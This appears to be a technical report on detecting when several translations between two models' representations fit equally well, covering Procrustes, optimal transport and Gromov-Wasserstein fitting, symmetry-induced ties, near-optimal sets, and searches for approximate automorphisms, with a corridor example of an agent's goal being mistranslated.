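# Detecting when several translations between two models' representations fit equally well

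## Translating between two models' representations, and why several translations can fit

A representation is the set of internal vectors or states a model uses to encode its inputs or its world. Two models trained separately end up with different representations, even when they learned much the same thing. The number of dimensions may differ, the axes mean different things, and no labels show which parts of one representation match which parts of the other. A correspondence, or translation, is a rule that pairs items, features or states in one representation with those in another. Researchers fit such rules to match images to captions across a vision model and a language model, to compare how people and neural networks arrange colours, to transfer a skill from one simulated body to another, and to transfer a goal from an agent's old model of the world to its new one.

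Fitting a translation means minimising an objective, a number that measures how badly a candidate correspondence fits. People usually accept the correspondence the solver returns, but several may share the lowest value. The solver then picks one arbitrarily, and nothing in its output reveals the tie. Sometimes the tie is harmless, but sometimes it reverses a goal in translation. Some checks can detect such ties, and the right one depends on the available data and the problem being solved.

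### Representations, distances and pairs

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a neural network's representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. For $N$ inputs and a layer of $d$ neurons, the matrix is $N \times d$, and row $i$ contains the layer's activations for input $i$.

Some differences between two such matrices don't matter. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so shuffling the columns makes no meaningful difference. Rotating or reflecting all the rows together preserves the distances and angles between them, and many similarity measures ignore these changes too. Choosing to ignore rotations can be a mistake, though. The survey gives the example of word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". A rotation would mix these axes together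 and lose the meanings that make them useful.

A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every two items within one representation. Rotating the representation doesn't change the matrix, and the matrix's size doesn't depend on the number of neurons in the layer, so it can be used to compare representations that share no coordinates. However, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs make many representations functionally equivalent, and that these equivalent representations can have different similarity matrices. Two networks can therefore perform the same function even if different items lie close together in each.

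The distinction between paired and unpaired data also matters throughout. With paired data, the researcher knows which items correspond, for instance because the same thousand sentences went through both models. Unpaired data are two sets of items with no known matches between them. An anchor is an item whose counterpart the researcher knows, and some datasets fall in between, with a handful of anchors among thousands of unpaired items.

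### Three fitting problems

With paired data, the standard problem is orthogonal Procrustes. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of vectors, with partners in the same row:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The best $Q$ rotates or reflects the first cloud of points so that the points lie as close as possible to their partners. A closed formula gives this $Q$, so no search is necessary.

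Optimal transport drops the pairing and asks for it instead. It needs a cost $C_{ij}$ for matching item $i$ on one side to item $j$ on the other, and it looks for a transport plan $P$, a table of how much of each item goes where:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} \quad \text{with row sums } a_i \text{ and column sums } b_j$$

The sums $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the items' weights, so all of each item's weight is transported. This is a linear program, and its solutions need not be unique, as Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. For example, if two sources are at opposite corners of a square and two targets are at the other corners, every source is one side length from every target. Both matchings therefore have the same transport cost, as does any mixture of them.

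A cost between items on different sides presupposes some common space. Where there is none, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment compares only the distances inside each representation. Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, set the two problems side by side; the second, with the same constraints on $P$, is

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left( D^X_{ik} - D^Y_{jl} \right)^2 P_{ij} P_{kl}$$

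where $D^X$ and $D^Y$ are the dissimilarity matrices. If the plan matches $i$ to $j$ and $k$ to $l$, then the distance from $i$ to $k$ should be close to the distance from $j$ to $l$. The plan now enters twice, which makes the problem quadratic and generally non-convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is not the best one. Peyré is blunt about how little a stopping point guarantees: the condition that essentially all solvers rely on does not certify even a local minimum.

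Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) combine these methods in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligning separately trained vision and language models without any paired examples. Their method groups each model's representations into 30 clusters and matches the cluster centres by their internal geometry, which is a small Gromov-Wasserstein problem. It repeats this 30 times and averages the results into a rough first correspondence. It then alternates between using the current rotation to match individual items (optimal transport) and using that matching to compute the best rotation (Procrustes).

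On a standard set of captioned photographs, an average of about 15% of the candidates lay closer to an item than its true match did. The figure would be 50% by chance, and it is 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Unpaired translation therefore works today, but only coarsely. It also depends heavily on where the search begins. Schnaus and colleagues report that random starting points give little matching signal.

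### Why a symmetry produces a tie

Suppose both sides have $N$ items and the correspondence is a strict one-to-one matching $\pi$, sending item $i$ to item $\pi(i)$. Up to a constant factor, the Gromov-Wasserstein objective becomes

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i,j} \left( D^X_{ij} - D^Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} \right)^2$$

An automorphism of $D^X$ is a relabelling $\sigma$ of its items that leaves every distance unchanged: $D^X_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)} = D^X_{ij}$ for all $i$ and $j$. The identity, which keeps every label in place, is always an automorphism. Four evenly spaced points on a line have exactly one other, which reverses their order.

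Now take any matching $\pi$ at all, and apply $\sigma$ first:

$$L(\pi \circ \sigma) = \sum_{i,j} \left( D^X_{ij} - D^Y_{\pi(\sigma(i))\pi(\sigma(j))} \right)^2 = \sum_{i,j} \left( D^X_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)} - D^Y_{\pi(\sigma(i))\pi(\sigma(j))} \right)^2 = L(\pi)$$

The middle step replaces $D^X_{ij}$ with $D^X_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$, which is equal to it because $\sigma$ is an automorphism. The last step renames $\sigma(i)$ as $k$ and $\sigma(j)$ as $l$. Since $\sigma$ is a relabelling, $k$ and $l$ run over all the items just as $i$ and $j$ did, so the sum is still $L(\pi)$.

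This proof holds for any matching $\pi$, so even the true matching shares its objective value with another one. $D^Y$ doesn't have to have a symmetry or be free of noise, because a symmetry on one side is enough. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the result as a theorem and conclude that the correspondence is identifiable at best up to such relabellings, whatever the sample size or optimiser.

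A better solver finds lower values, so it can't help choose between the twins, which have the same value. Xu and Kanan tested this with nine simulated hues spaced evenly around a colour circle. They raised the number of restarts (runs of the solver from new random starting points) from 5 to 320. The average displacement (how far items end up from their true counterparts, as a share of the set's diameter) fell from 0.638 to 0.623. With the same noise, the same solver matched nine irregularly placed points correctly at every number of restarts.

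New data can help break a tie between translations if they include an item that breaks the symmetry, such as a paler or darker colour off the hue circle, or outside information about which item is which. Measuring the same items more precisely does not help if the underlying distances are symmetric, because better measurements converge on a symmetric table. Adding items of the same kind does not help either. Xu and Kanan went from 6 hues on the circle to 72, and the symmetry remained. Paired data remove this sort of tie altogether because the pairing is given, though a paired fit can still be loose for other reasons.

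Researchers knew about the problem before anyone stated the theorem in this form. Demetci and colleagues write that the user must choose the "right" distance-preserving transformation from several with the same value. They give the example of a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, with no change in the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. In their experiment on two collections of handwritten digits, the method tended to confuse 6 with 2, which they attributed to the two digits being near mirror images.

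Learned representations rarely have an exact automorphism, but they often have an approximate one. An approximate automorphism makes different translations fit almost equally well, and there are measures of how close their fits are.

### An agent in a corridor

Mistranslating a goal is more serious than confusing two digits. Peter de Blanc (2011) gives a clear example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent whose utility function, the rule assigning worth to states, is defined over the states of its current model of the world. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, the utility function doesn't apply to the new states until someone translates it.

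De Blanc works with finite state models. At each time step, the model takes in an action, moves to a hidden state, and emits a sensor reading. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor readings, since these belong to the agent's body.

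He looks for a stochastic map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, so a new state may map to a mixture of old states. Given $\phi$, he can translate the goal by assigning each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by the mixture. The new utility function is $U \circ \phi$.

To pin $\phi$ down he adds a second map running the other way, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, translate the new state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The prediction should come close to what the new model itself gives. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the sensor readings should agree as well. All of this goes into one objective:

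$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$, summed over the columns of the two matrices. It is zero when prediction $q$ equals truth $p$, and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. (The formula as printed in the paper puts both maps around the sensor matrices, and with three sensor readings and four states those products do not exist. De Blanc's prose describes the version here.)

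De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors report whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still stand at the right end, and de Blanc wanted a procedure that reaches this answer without being told it.

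He ran a simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps any small change that lowers the objective. It found several local optima, where no small change helps. The best map from 10 runs sends new cells 1 and 2 to old cells 1 and 2, sends new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4, and splits new cell 3 about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Composing the goal with this map gives new cell 5 a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent goes to the right end.

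De Blanc also remarks that going from one model to the other and back, in either order, nearly recovers the starting point. This overstates the accuracy in the middle of the corridor, where a trip from the new model's third cell to the old model and back returns to the third cell with probability 0.276 and otherwise usually lands on one of its neighbours. A round trip from either end almost always returns to that end, and only the ends matter for this goal.

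The paper does not report how the other local optima scored or which actions they would have led the agent to take. Keeping the best of 10 runs is reasonable as long as the runs differ in quality. Here, a translation that mirrored the corridor would have scored much worse, because it maps the new right end to the old left end, where the sensors read "left end". This makes the second term of the objective infinite.

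### The same corridor with two equally good translations

Two changes are needed to make the mirrored corridor win as often as the true one. This derivation is this report's own, not de Blanc's. First, the sensors report only "end" or "not end". Second, a single action replaces the original two. It moves left or right with probability ½ each, and stays put if a wall is in the way.

Let $J$ be the matrix that reverses the order of the four old cells. Applying it twice restores the original order. The old model looks the same from either end, so $J$ is an automorphism of it, meaning that $J T_0 J = T_0$ and $A_0 J = A_0$. Any pair of maps $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ has a mirrored pair, $J\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}J$. We can then evaluate the objective for the mirrored pair term by term.

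Replacing $\phi$ with $J\phi$ does not change the predictions about the new corridor, because $\phi^{-1} J T_0 J \phi = \phi^{-1} T_0 \phi$ and $A_0 J \phi = A_0 \phi$. The predictions about the old corridor become $J \phi T_1 \phi^{-1} J$ and $A_1 \phi^{-1} J$, which are the earlier predictions with the old cells in reverse order. These are compared with the true $T_0$ and $A_0$, which stay the same when the cells are reversed. The divergences are therefore the same ones in a different order, and their total does not change.

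The two translations tie exactly, whichever pair of maps one starts from. Starting from de Blanc's, they look like this:

| New cell | Old cell, de Blanc's map | Old cell, mirrored map | Worth for "right end", de Blanc's map | Worth for "right end", mirrored map | Worth for "either end", both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
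| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mirrored map fits as well as any other translation, but it puts the agent's goal at the wrong end of the corridor. The agent cannot act on this error yet, because its only action is a random step. If it later gains a way to steer, which the old model did not have, it will walk to the left end and stay there.

The choice between the maps doesn't affect the goal "stand at either end". Reversing the old corridor swaps the two end cells, which this goal values equally, so $UJ = U$. The same idea gives a general test for whether a value is unaffected by an ambiguity.

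A map that splits every new cell evenly between an old cell and its mirror image fits much worse than one that favours either side. After one random step, the even split spreads equally over all four old cells, wherever the agent started. The old model then makes the same prediction from every cell of the new corridor, which adds at least 4.58 to the objective, in natural-log units. The predictions about the old corridor add at least 2.77 more, for a total of at least 7.35. De Blanc's printed maps score about 3.4 in total on the altered problem. A solver that minimises this objective will therefore settle on one side, and the random starting values determine which.

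Both changes to the example are necessary for the mirrored map to fit. If the sensors can tell the ends apart, the mirrored map predicts "left end" where the agent reads "right end". If the sensors stay crude but the left and right actions are restored, the mirrored map predicts that a step left from the new right end hits a wall, when it actually leads to the fourth cell. Either mistake makes the objective infinite.

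The second case depends on "left" meaning the same action in both models. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines when two decision problems are the same up to labels, and its definition lets actions and observations swap names along with states. It requires only that transitions, observations, rewards and the distribution of starting states carry over. By that standard, the corridor with left and right actions is still symmetric, since one can reverse the cells and exchange the two action names. If an agent had also lost track of which motor was which, the two translations would again fit equally well. An agent that knew it had started at the left end could tell them apart, provided the objective took the starting state into account.

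A case similar to the mirrored corridor occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained one simulated body to imitate another by minimising the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between their behaviours, with no reward from the task. This worked when the learner's maze was a mirror image of the expert's, because every behaviour whose internal distances matched the expert's was also a good way through the maze. The method worked less reliably when a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, because the walker learned to move either forward, as intended, or backward, depending on the random seed.

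Fickinger and colleagues observe that running several seeds is enough to find a good policy. That is true for someone who can watch the walkers and already knows they should move forward, but the training objective does not specify the direction.

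## Deciding when two translations are equally good and when they differ

Most pairs of translations are harder to tell apart than a walker that goes backward and one that goes forward. Two runs of a solver on real data usually return slightly different correspondences with slightly different objectives, and someone has to decide whether these are different answers or the same answer with some noise. That decision requires a tolerance, which sets how much worse an objective can be and still count as equally good, and a distance beyond which two correspondences count as different.

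*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) requires the same two choices when comparing models that predict risks. The user specifies which models are "competing" and which predictions are "conflicting". In one example, two classifiers give the same yes-or-no answers, but one puts the risk for a data point at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Whether these predictions conflict depends on how people will use the risk estimate.

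### The near-optimal set

Let $L^*$ be the best objective anyone has found and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. The near-optimal set contains every correspondence $T$ that comes within the tolerance of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, T : L(T) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

Statisticians call a set of predictive models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term's use in modelling to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can reach similar error rates. Related work uses the terms "underspecification" and "model multiplicity".

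Even 30 items allow more than $10^{32}$ one-to-one matchings, so nobody can list every translation that fits equally well. Researchers work with the ones they have found, which for one-to-one matchings usually come from restarts. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call the set of found solutions the empirical Rashomon set and warn that it contains only what the training procedure can reach.

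### Setting the tolerance from noise

The tolerance should be about as large as the difference that noise alone could produce between two equally good translations. Researchers often choose a round figure such as 1%, but Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, derived theirs from the data. They trained 1,000 medical image classifiers in 20 groups of 50. The classifiers in a group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. For each group, the researchers put a confidence interval around the best error rate, then found the smallest error rate above it whose own interval did not overlap with the first.

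With only 78 breast ultrasound images for validation, a best error rate of 5.1% gave a limit of 21.8%. With 1,712 images of blood cells, a best rate of 0.7% gave a limit of 1.8%. Only two of the 1,000 models were distinguishably worse than the best in their group.

That count is so low partly because the test is weak. It ignores that all the models in a group were evaluated on the same images. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which compares two models image by image and uses only the images that exactly one of them gets right. For one architecture on abdominal scans, just 16.3% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best model on the validation images by this test. A comparison of two correspondences should likewise evaluate both on the same items and estimate the noise in the difference between their objectives.

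The choice of reference also affects how many alternatives count as equally good. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared the same group with the first model they trained, 85.7% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from it. When a model is chosen for its top score, some of its lead is probably due to luck. One remedy is to choose the reference using one part of the data and measure the gaps on another.

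Bootstrap resampling can estimate the noise in the difference between two correspondences' objectives. Each repetition draws $N$ items at random with replacement from the original $N$, computes both objectives on the drawn items without refitting either correspondence, and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences from a thousand repetitions include zero, the data don't show which correspondence is better.

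When an item appears twice in a resample, the distance between its two copies is zero in both models, so that pair fits perfectly under any correspondence. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, leave such pairs out when they resample dissimilarity matrices.

If the distances come from human judgements or brain recordings, the choice of subjects adds another source of variation. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling subjects and items together counts the measurement noise three times. Let $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ be the variances due to subjects, items and noise. Resampling only subjects gives about $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2$, resampling only items gives $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2$, and resampling both gives $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 3\sigma_n^2$. Their correction is to double the sum of the first two and subtract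 the third:

$$2\left(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\sigma_n^2\right) - \left(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 3\sigma_n^2\right) = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2$$

A neural network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so to repeat a measurement, one has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a sentence or the crop of an image.

Another option is to split the units of one network's representation into two halves, as Xu and Kanan did, and treat the halves as separate representations of the same items. The correct matching is known, because each item matches itself. Its objective value shows how badly a correct matching can fit when the two sides differ only in their units, and many random splits show how much this value varies. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* used 100 random splits of its participants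 to estimate the noise in dissimilarity matrices, with a correction because each half contains only half the data. Two separately trained models also differ in ways unrelated to noise, so even their correct matching will probably fit worse than the split halves do.

### When the tolerance is too tight or too loose

A tolerance that is too tight excludes real rivals with slightly worse objective values and leaves only near-copies of the best solution, while one that is too loose admits poor fits. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) describes both failures for committees of predictors and recommends, when in doubt, a tolerance slightly larger than the initial data suggest. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) supports this choice by proving that if the tolerance is widened by a term that depends on the sample size, the estimated set contains the whole true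 set with high probability. A wider tolerance also suits a search for ties, because someone can inspect and dismiss a false rival but won't notice a missing one.

The size of the set is a poor measure of how ambiguous a translation is. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), the set contains $B^N$ models, where $N$ is the size of the problem and $B$ rises from 1 towards 2 as the tolerance grows. A set of correspondences can become this large through trivial differences. If a collection contains 20 pairs of near-duplicates, swapping or not swapping each pair gives $2^{20}$ (over a million) correspondences that all mean practically the same thing.

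### Measuring how far apart two correspondences are

The simplest distance compares two correspondences as matrices, entry by entry. For one-to-one matchings, every item that gets a different partner changes two entries, so $\lVert P_1 - P_2 \rVert_F^2$ is twice the number of items matched differently. This distance therefore gives the same information as the share of items matched differently, and neither depends on how far an item has moved. On a set of 93 colours, Xu and Kanan's solver never recovered the matching exactly because it always swapped some pair of near-duplicates, but with enough restarts the average displacement from the true matching fell to 0.052.

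Displacement can also compare two candidates when nobody knows the truth:

$$d(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{D^Y_{\pi_1(i)\,\pi_2(i)}}{\max_{j,k} D^Y_{jk}}$$

*FUSE* (2025), a method for matching 3D shapes, uses this formula with the true map as one of the two maps. The formula also explains why the displacement for Xu and Kanan's nine evenly spaced hues stayed near 0.63. The hue circle's 18 symmetries fit equally well, and the solver did no better than picking one of them at random, which gives an expected displacement of 0.64 in straight-line distance.

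A small average displacement can include a few large errors. Moving one item in a hundred by the full diameter gives the same average, 0.01, as moving every item by 1% of the diameter, so it helps to count large moves as well. Xu and Kanan consider an item renamed if it moves more than a quarter of the diameter, and they use this count to define "catastrophic cost", the lowest cost of any relabelling that renames at least half the items.

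When translations are rotations or other linear maps, a large entry-by-entry difference between them may be harmless. Suppose a translation $T$ feeds into a linear readout $W$, and a second translation is $TQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Refitting the readout to the second translation can turn $W$ into $Q^{-1}W$, which gives identical outputs because $(TQ)(Q^{-1}W) = TW$. If the readout is fixed, nothing undoes the rotation, and it can change every output.

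The most direct way to compare two translations is to run both on the same inputs, pass the results through whatever will use them, and measure the difference. The inputs have to resemble those the translation will be used on, because two translations can agree on every test sentence and still disagree elsewhere. If the translation carries a goal, the output to compare is the value the translated goal assigns to each state.

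Researchers who match shapes have long had to distinguish a renaming from ordinary error. In *Conjugate Product Graphs for Globally Optimal 2D-3D Shape Matching* (2022), the method often found a plausible matching for human body scans but with left and right swapped. The paper reports the method's errors both with these flips and after the researchers removed them by hand. Without the flips, the method was about as accurate as an earlier one that used a preliminary matching.

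### Grouping solutions into clusters

Once the distance between solutions is defined, near-optimal solutions can be clustered. A safe rule is to put solutions in the same cluster only if every pair of them is closer than a chosen cutoff. A looser rule, which adds a solution whenever it is close to any one member, can group very different solutions together. For example, with 72 evenly spaced hues, rotating the circle by one place gives a displacement of only 0.04, but 36 such steps take every hue to its opposite, a displacement of 1. The looser rule would put all these rotations in one cluster.

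Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Two models each represent six shades of grey by a single lightness value:

| Shade | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Charcoal | 20 | 21 |
| Mid grey 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Mid grey 2 | 52 | 52 |
| Light grey | 81 | 79 |
| White | 100 | 100 |

Five runs of a solver return five matchings. The objective is the squared mismatch in distance, averaged over the 15 pairs of shades.

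| Solution | Objective | Shades matched differently from A | Displacement from A | Shades renamed relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every shade to itself | 2.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: A with the mid greys swapped | 5.60 | 2 | 0.007 | 0 |
| C: dark and light reversed | 2.93 | 6 | 0.533 | 4 |
| D: C with the mid greys swapped | 6.13 | 4 | 0.527 | 4 |
| E: A with black and charcoal swapped | 226.40 | 2 | 0.070 | 0 |

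Suppose resampling gives a tolerance of 4. Then A, B, C and D are near-optimal and E is not. With a displacement cutoff of 0.1, the four form two clusters, A with B and C with D. A useful report would give the number of clusters (two), the best objective in each (2.40 and 2.93), and the smallest displacement between them (0.527), compared with 0.007 within each cluster. The data therefore allow two translations, one of which turns black into white.

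Comparing translations by the share of shades they match differently would have been misleading here. By that measure, B and E are equally far from A, even though B fits nearly as well as A but E fits terribly. D is also closer to A than C is, although C and D both reverse the scale.

A tolerance of 0.5 would narrowly exclude C, leaving A as the only solution and hiding the reversal. A tolerance of 250 would include E, but E would join A's cluster, so there would still be two clusters. Repeating the grouping at several tolerances shows whether the number of clusters stays the same.

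### What carries over from equally accurate predictors

Two measures from research on predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models, can summarize a near-optimal set. Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least two members disagree. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines discrepancy as the largest share of items on which any single member disagrees with a reference model. In the grey example, both are four out of six if only a renaming counts as disagreement. Checking each shade separately also shows that the two mid greys are safe under either translation.

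Apicella and colleagues measured ambiguity in pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, near-optimal networks disagreed on up to about 50% of the images, and this share levelled off at moderate tolerances. Larger sets of near-optimal networks did not necessarily disagree more. On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights often produced the smallest sets but the most disagreement.

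A small set can be enough if its members are varied. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models closely approximated the ambiguity of a set of roughly two million. This is a reason to look for correspondences in new clusters rather than collect more from a known one.

Per-item scores should use one representative per cluster so that trivial swaps don't affect them. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses obscurity, the share of the other near-optimal models that disagree with the best one on an item. For black, the score would be two thirds, because C and D disagree with A while B agrees. If the solver had missed D, the score would be one half, although the ambiguity is the same.

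Labels also limit how much accurate predictors can disagree. The CIFAR-10 networks were each wrong on about 14% of the images, so any two could disagree on at most about 28%. An unpaired correspondence has no labels, so two solutions with exactly the same objective value can differ on every item. Even when solutions agree, they may all be wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) give the same warning about predictors in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

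The usual remedy for having several good predictors is to combine them, which Apicella and colleagues suggest doing by voting or by averaging their probabilities. This doesn't work as well for translations. Averaging A with C would match black half to black and half to white, and that kind of even split fitted very badly in the corridor. Averaging makes sense within a cluster, where the translations differ only in details.

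## Testing the representation for symmetries before fitting

A symmetry test can come before any fitting, whereas clustering solutions requires fitting the translation many times. An automorphism of one representation produces a tie whatever the other representation looks like, so a single dissimilarity matrix is enough to look for automorphisms before choosing a solver or a second model.

### What a relabelling costs

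Let $P_\sigma$ be the permutation matrix of a relabelling $\sigma$, so that $P_\sigma D P_\sigma^\top$ is the same table of distances with the items relabelled. The cost of the relabelling is the relative size of the change:

$$c(\sigma) = \frac{\lVert D - P_\sigma D P_\sigma^\top \rVert_F}{\lVert D \rVert_F}$$

Automorphisms cost exactly 0, and approximate automorphisms cost a little more. The identity always costs 0 and doesn't count.

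This cost also limits how much worse a rival translation can fit. By the triangle inequality, every matching $\pi$ out of the model satisfies

$$\sqrt{L(\pi \circ \sigma)} \le \sqrt{L(\pi)} + c(\sigma)\,\lVert D^X \rVert_F$$

A cheap relabelling of one model therefore guarantees a close rival to every translation, including the true one.

The four corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.05 have six pairwise distances. Two are 1, two are 1.05, and both diagonals are 1.45. The distance matrix includes each pair twice, so its norm is $\sqrt{16.82} \approx 4.10$. A half-turn, or a reflection across either midline, moves every side onto a side of the same length and leaves the matrix unchanged. A quarter-turn swaps the long and short sides, which changes eight entries by 0.05 each. The change has norm $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$, which is 0.034 of the norm of the matrix.

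| Relabellings of the four corners | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, half-turn, reflections across the midlines | 4 | 0 |
| Quarter-turns, reflections across the diagonals | 4 | 0.034 |
| All others, which put a diagonal where a side was | 16 | 0.276 to 0.310 |

Whether 0.034 is small enough to worry about depends on the noise. Suppose a second model contains the same rectangle, but with independent, normally distributed errors in its six distances. The quarter-turned matching fits better than the true one about 16% of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 0.6% of the time if it is 0.02. The half-turned matching fits exactly as well as the true one at any noise level.

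The invented grey scale from the previous section would have failed this test before any solver ran. In the first model's distances, reversing dark and light produces a mismatch of only 0.014, less than the 0.042 produced by swapping the two nearly identical mid greys.

### Searching for cheap relabellings

For a small set, a computer can try every relabelling. Nine items have 362,880 relabellings, and Xu and Kanan enumerated all of them for one set of colours. Twelve items have 479 million, so full enumeration stops being practical at around a dozen items.

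Programs for exact automorphisms go much further, but they work on graphs, where two items are either linked or not. *Practical graph isomorphism, II* (2013) describes two of them, nauty and Traces. They single out one item at a time and split the rest into ever finer groups, until every item is in its own group. If two different sequences of choices end in the same graph, they reveal an automorphism. To use such a program on distances, one must first round them into classes, and the result can depend on the rounding. The rectangle has 4 automorphisms if its distances keep two decimals, 8 if they are rounded to the nearest 0.2, and 24 if rounded to whole numbers.

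The alternative is to align the representation with itself and look for good solutions other than the identity. Any method for matching two matrices can do this if it receives the same matrix twice, but it will find the identity, which fits perfectly, unless that solution is excluded. *Approximate Network Symmetry* (Liu, 2020) excludes it by allowing only relabellings that move every item. This restriction is too strict because it also excludes reflections of nine evenly spaced hues, which always leave one hue in place.

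Pidnebesna, Hartman and colleagues (2023), in *Computing approximate symmetries of complex networks*, put a price on unmoved items instead. For a network with adjacency matrix $A$ (1 for each linked pair, 0 otherwise), they minimise

$$-\operatorname{tr}(A P A^\top P^\top) + \sum_i c_i P_{ii}$$

where $c_i$ is the price of leaving item $i$ where it was. $P$ ranges over non-negative tables whose rows and columns each sum to 1, and the last step rounds the best table to a one-to-one relabelling. Apart from a scale factor, these tables are transport plans with equal weights. The method is close to a Gromov-Wasserstein alignment of a network with itself.

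The price of staying put matters a good deal. Hartman, Hlinka and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Guided Optimization Strategies for Approximate Network Symmetry Detection*, divide the total change by the number of entries that could have changed. If a relabelling leaves $F$ of $n$ items in place, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert A - P A P^\top \rVert_1}{n(n-1) - F(F-1)}$$

where the norm is now the sum of absolute differences. Even this didn't stop near-identity answers. On a set of densely linked brain networks, one solver achieved the lowest score of any method with a map that left 86 of the 90 regions where they were. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the search itself needs a cap on unmoved items, and they set it at a quarter. For distances instead of links, the cost carries over unchanged, but the normalisation and the cap would have to be restated.

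A cap can also rule out every correct answer. In a network of 198 jazz bands and musicians' collaborations, all 128 automorphisms only swap "twins", nodes with exactly the same neighbours. The cap would rule them all out, so Hartman and colleagues relaxed it there. Someone checking a translation would usually rather keep the cap, because confusing twins rarely does harm.

Hartman and colleagues compared several search methods on 44 types of synthetic network. Tabu search had the lowest median score on every type, sometimes tied with others. At each step it examines every swap of two items and makes the best one, even if that worsens the score, then forbids undoing the swap for a while. This helps it escape local optima. A run on 100 nodes took about half a minute.

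Favouring swaps between items with similar lists of distances to everything else can speed up the search, because an automorphism can only exchange items whose lists are the same. Hartman and colleagues used the network equivalents of these lists, such as the number of links at each node. In networks with a hidden mirror symmetry, five guided methods found the exact mirror in at least 85% of runs, compared with at most 41% for the same methods without guidance.

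However, guided runs tend to find the same relabelling. On the brain networks, guided tabu runs agreed with each other on 42% to 70% of regions, while unguided runs agreed on 8% to 23%. Finding ties requires a variety of relabellings, so it makes sense to use both guided and unguided runs.

### Starting from a suspected symmetry

Researchers often already have a symmetry in mind. For example, they can test all 18 symmetries of nine evenly spaced hues on a circle without searching for them. Xu and Kanan argue that a check should always include the symmetries built into the items. Their example is the icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners. Sending each corner to the opposite one preserves every distance, but a random sample of relabellings will almost certainly miss that map.

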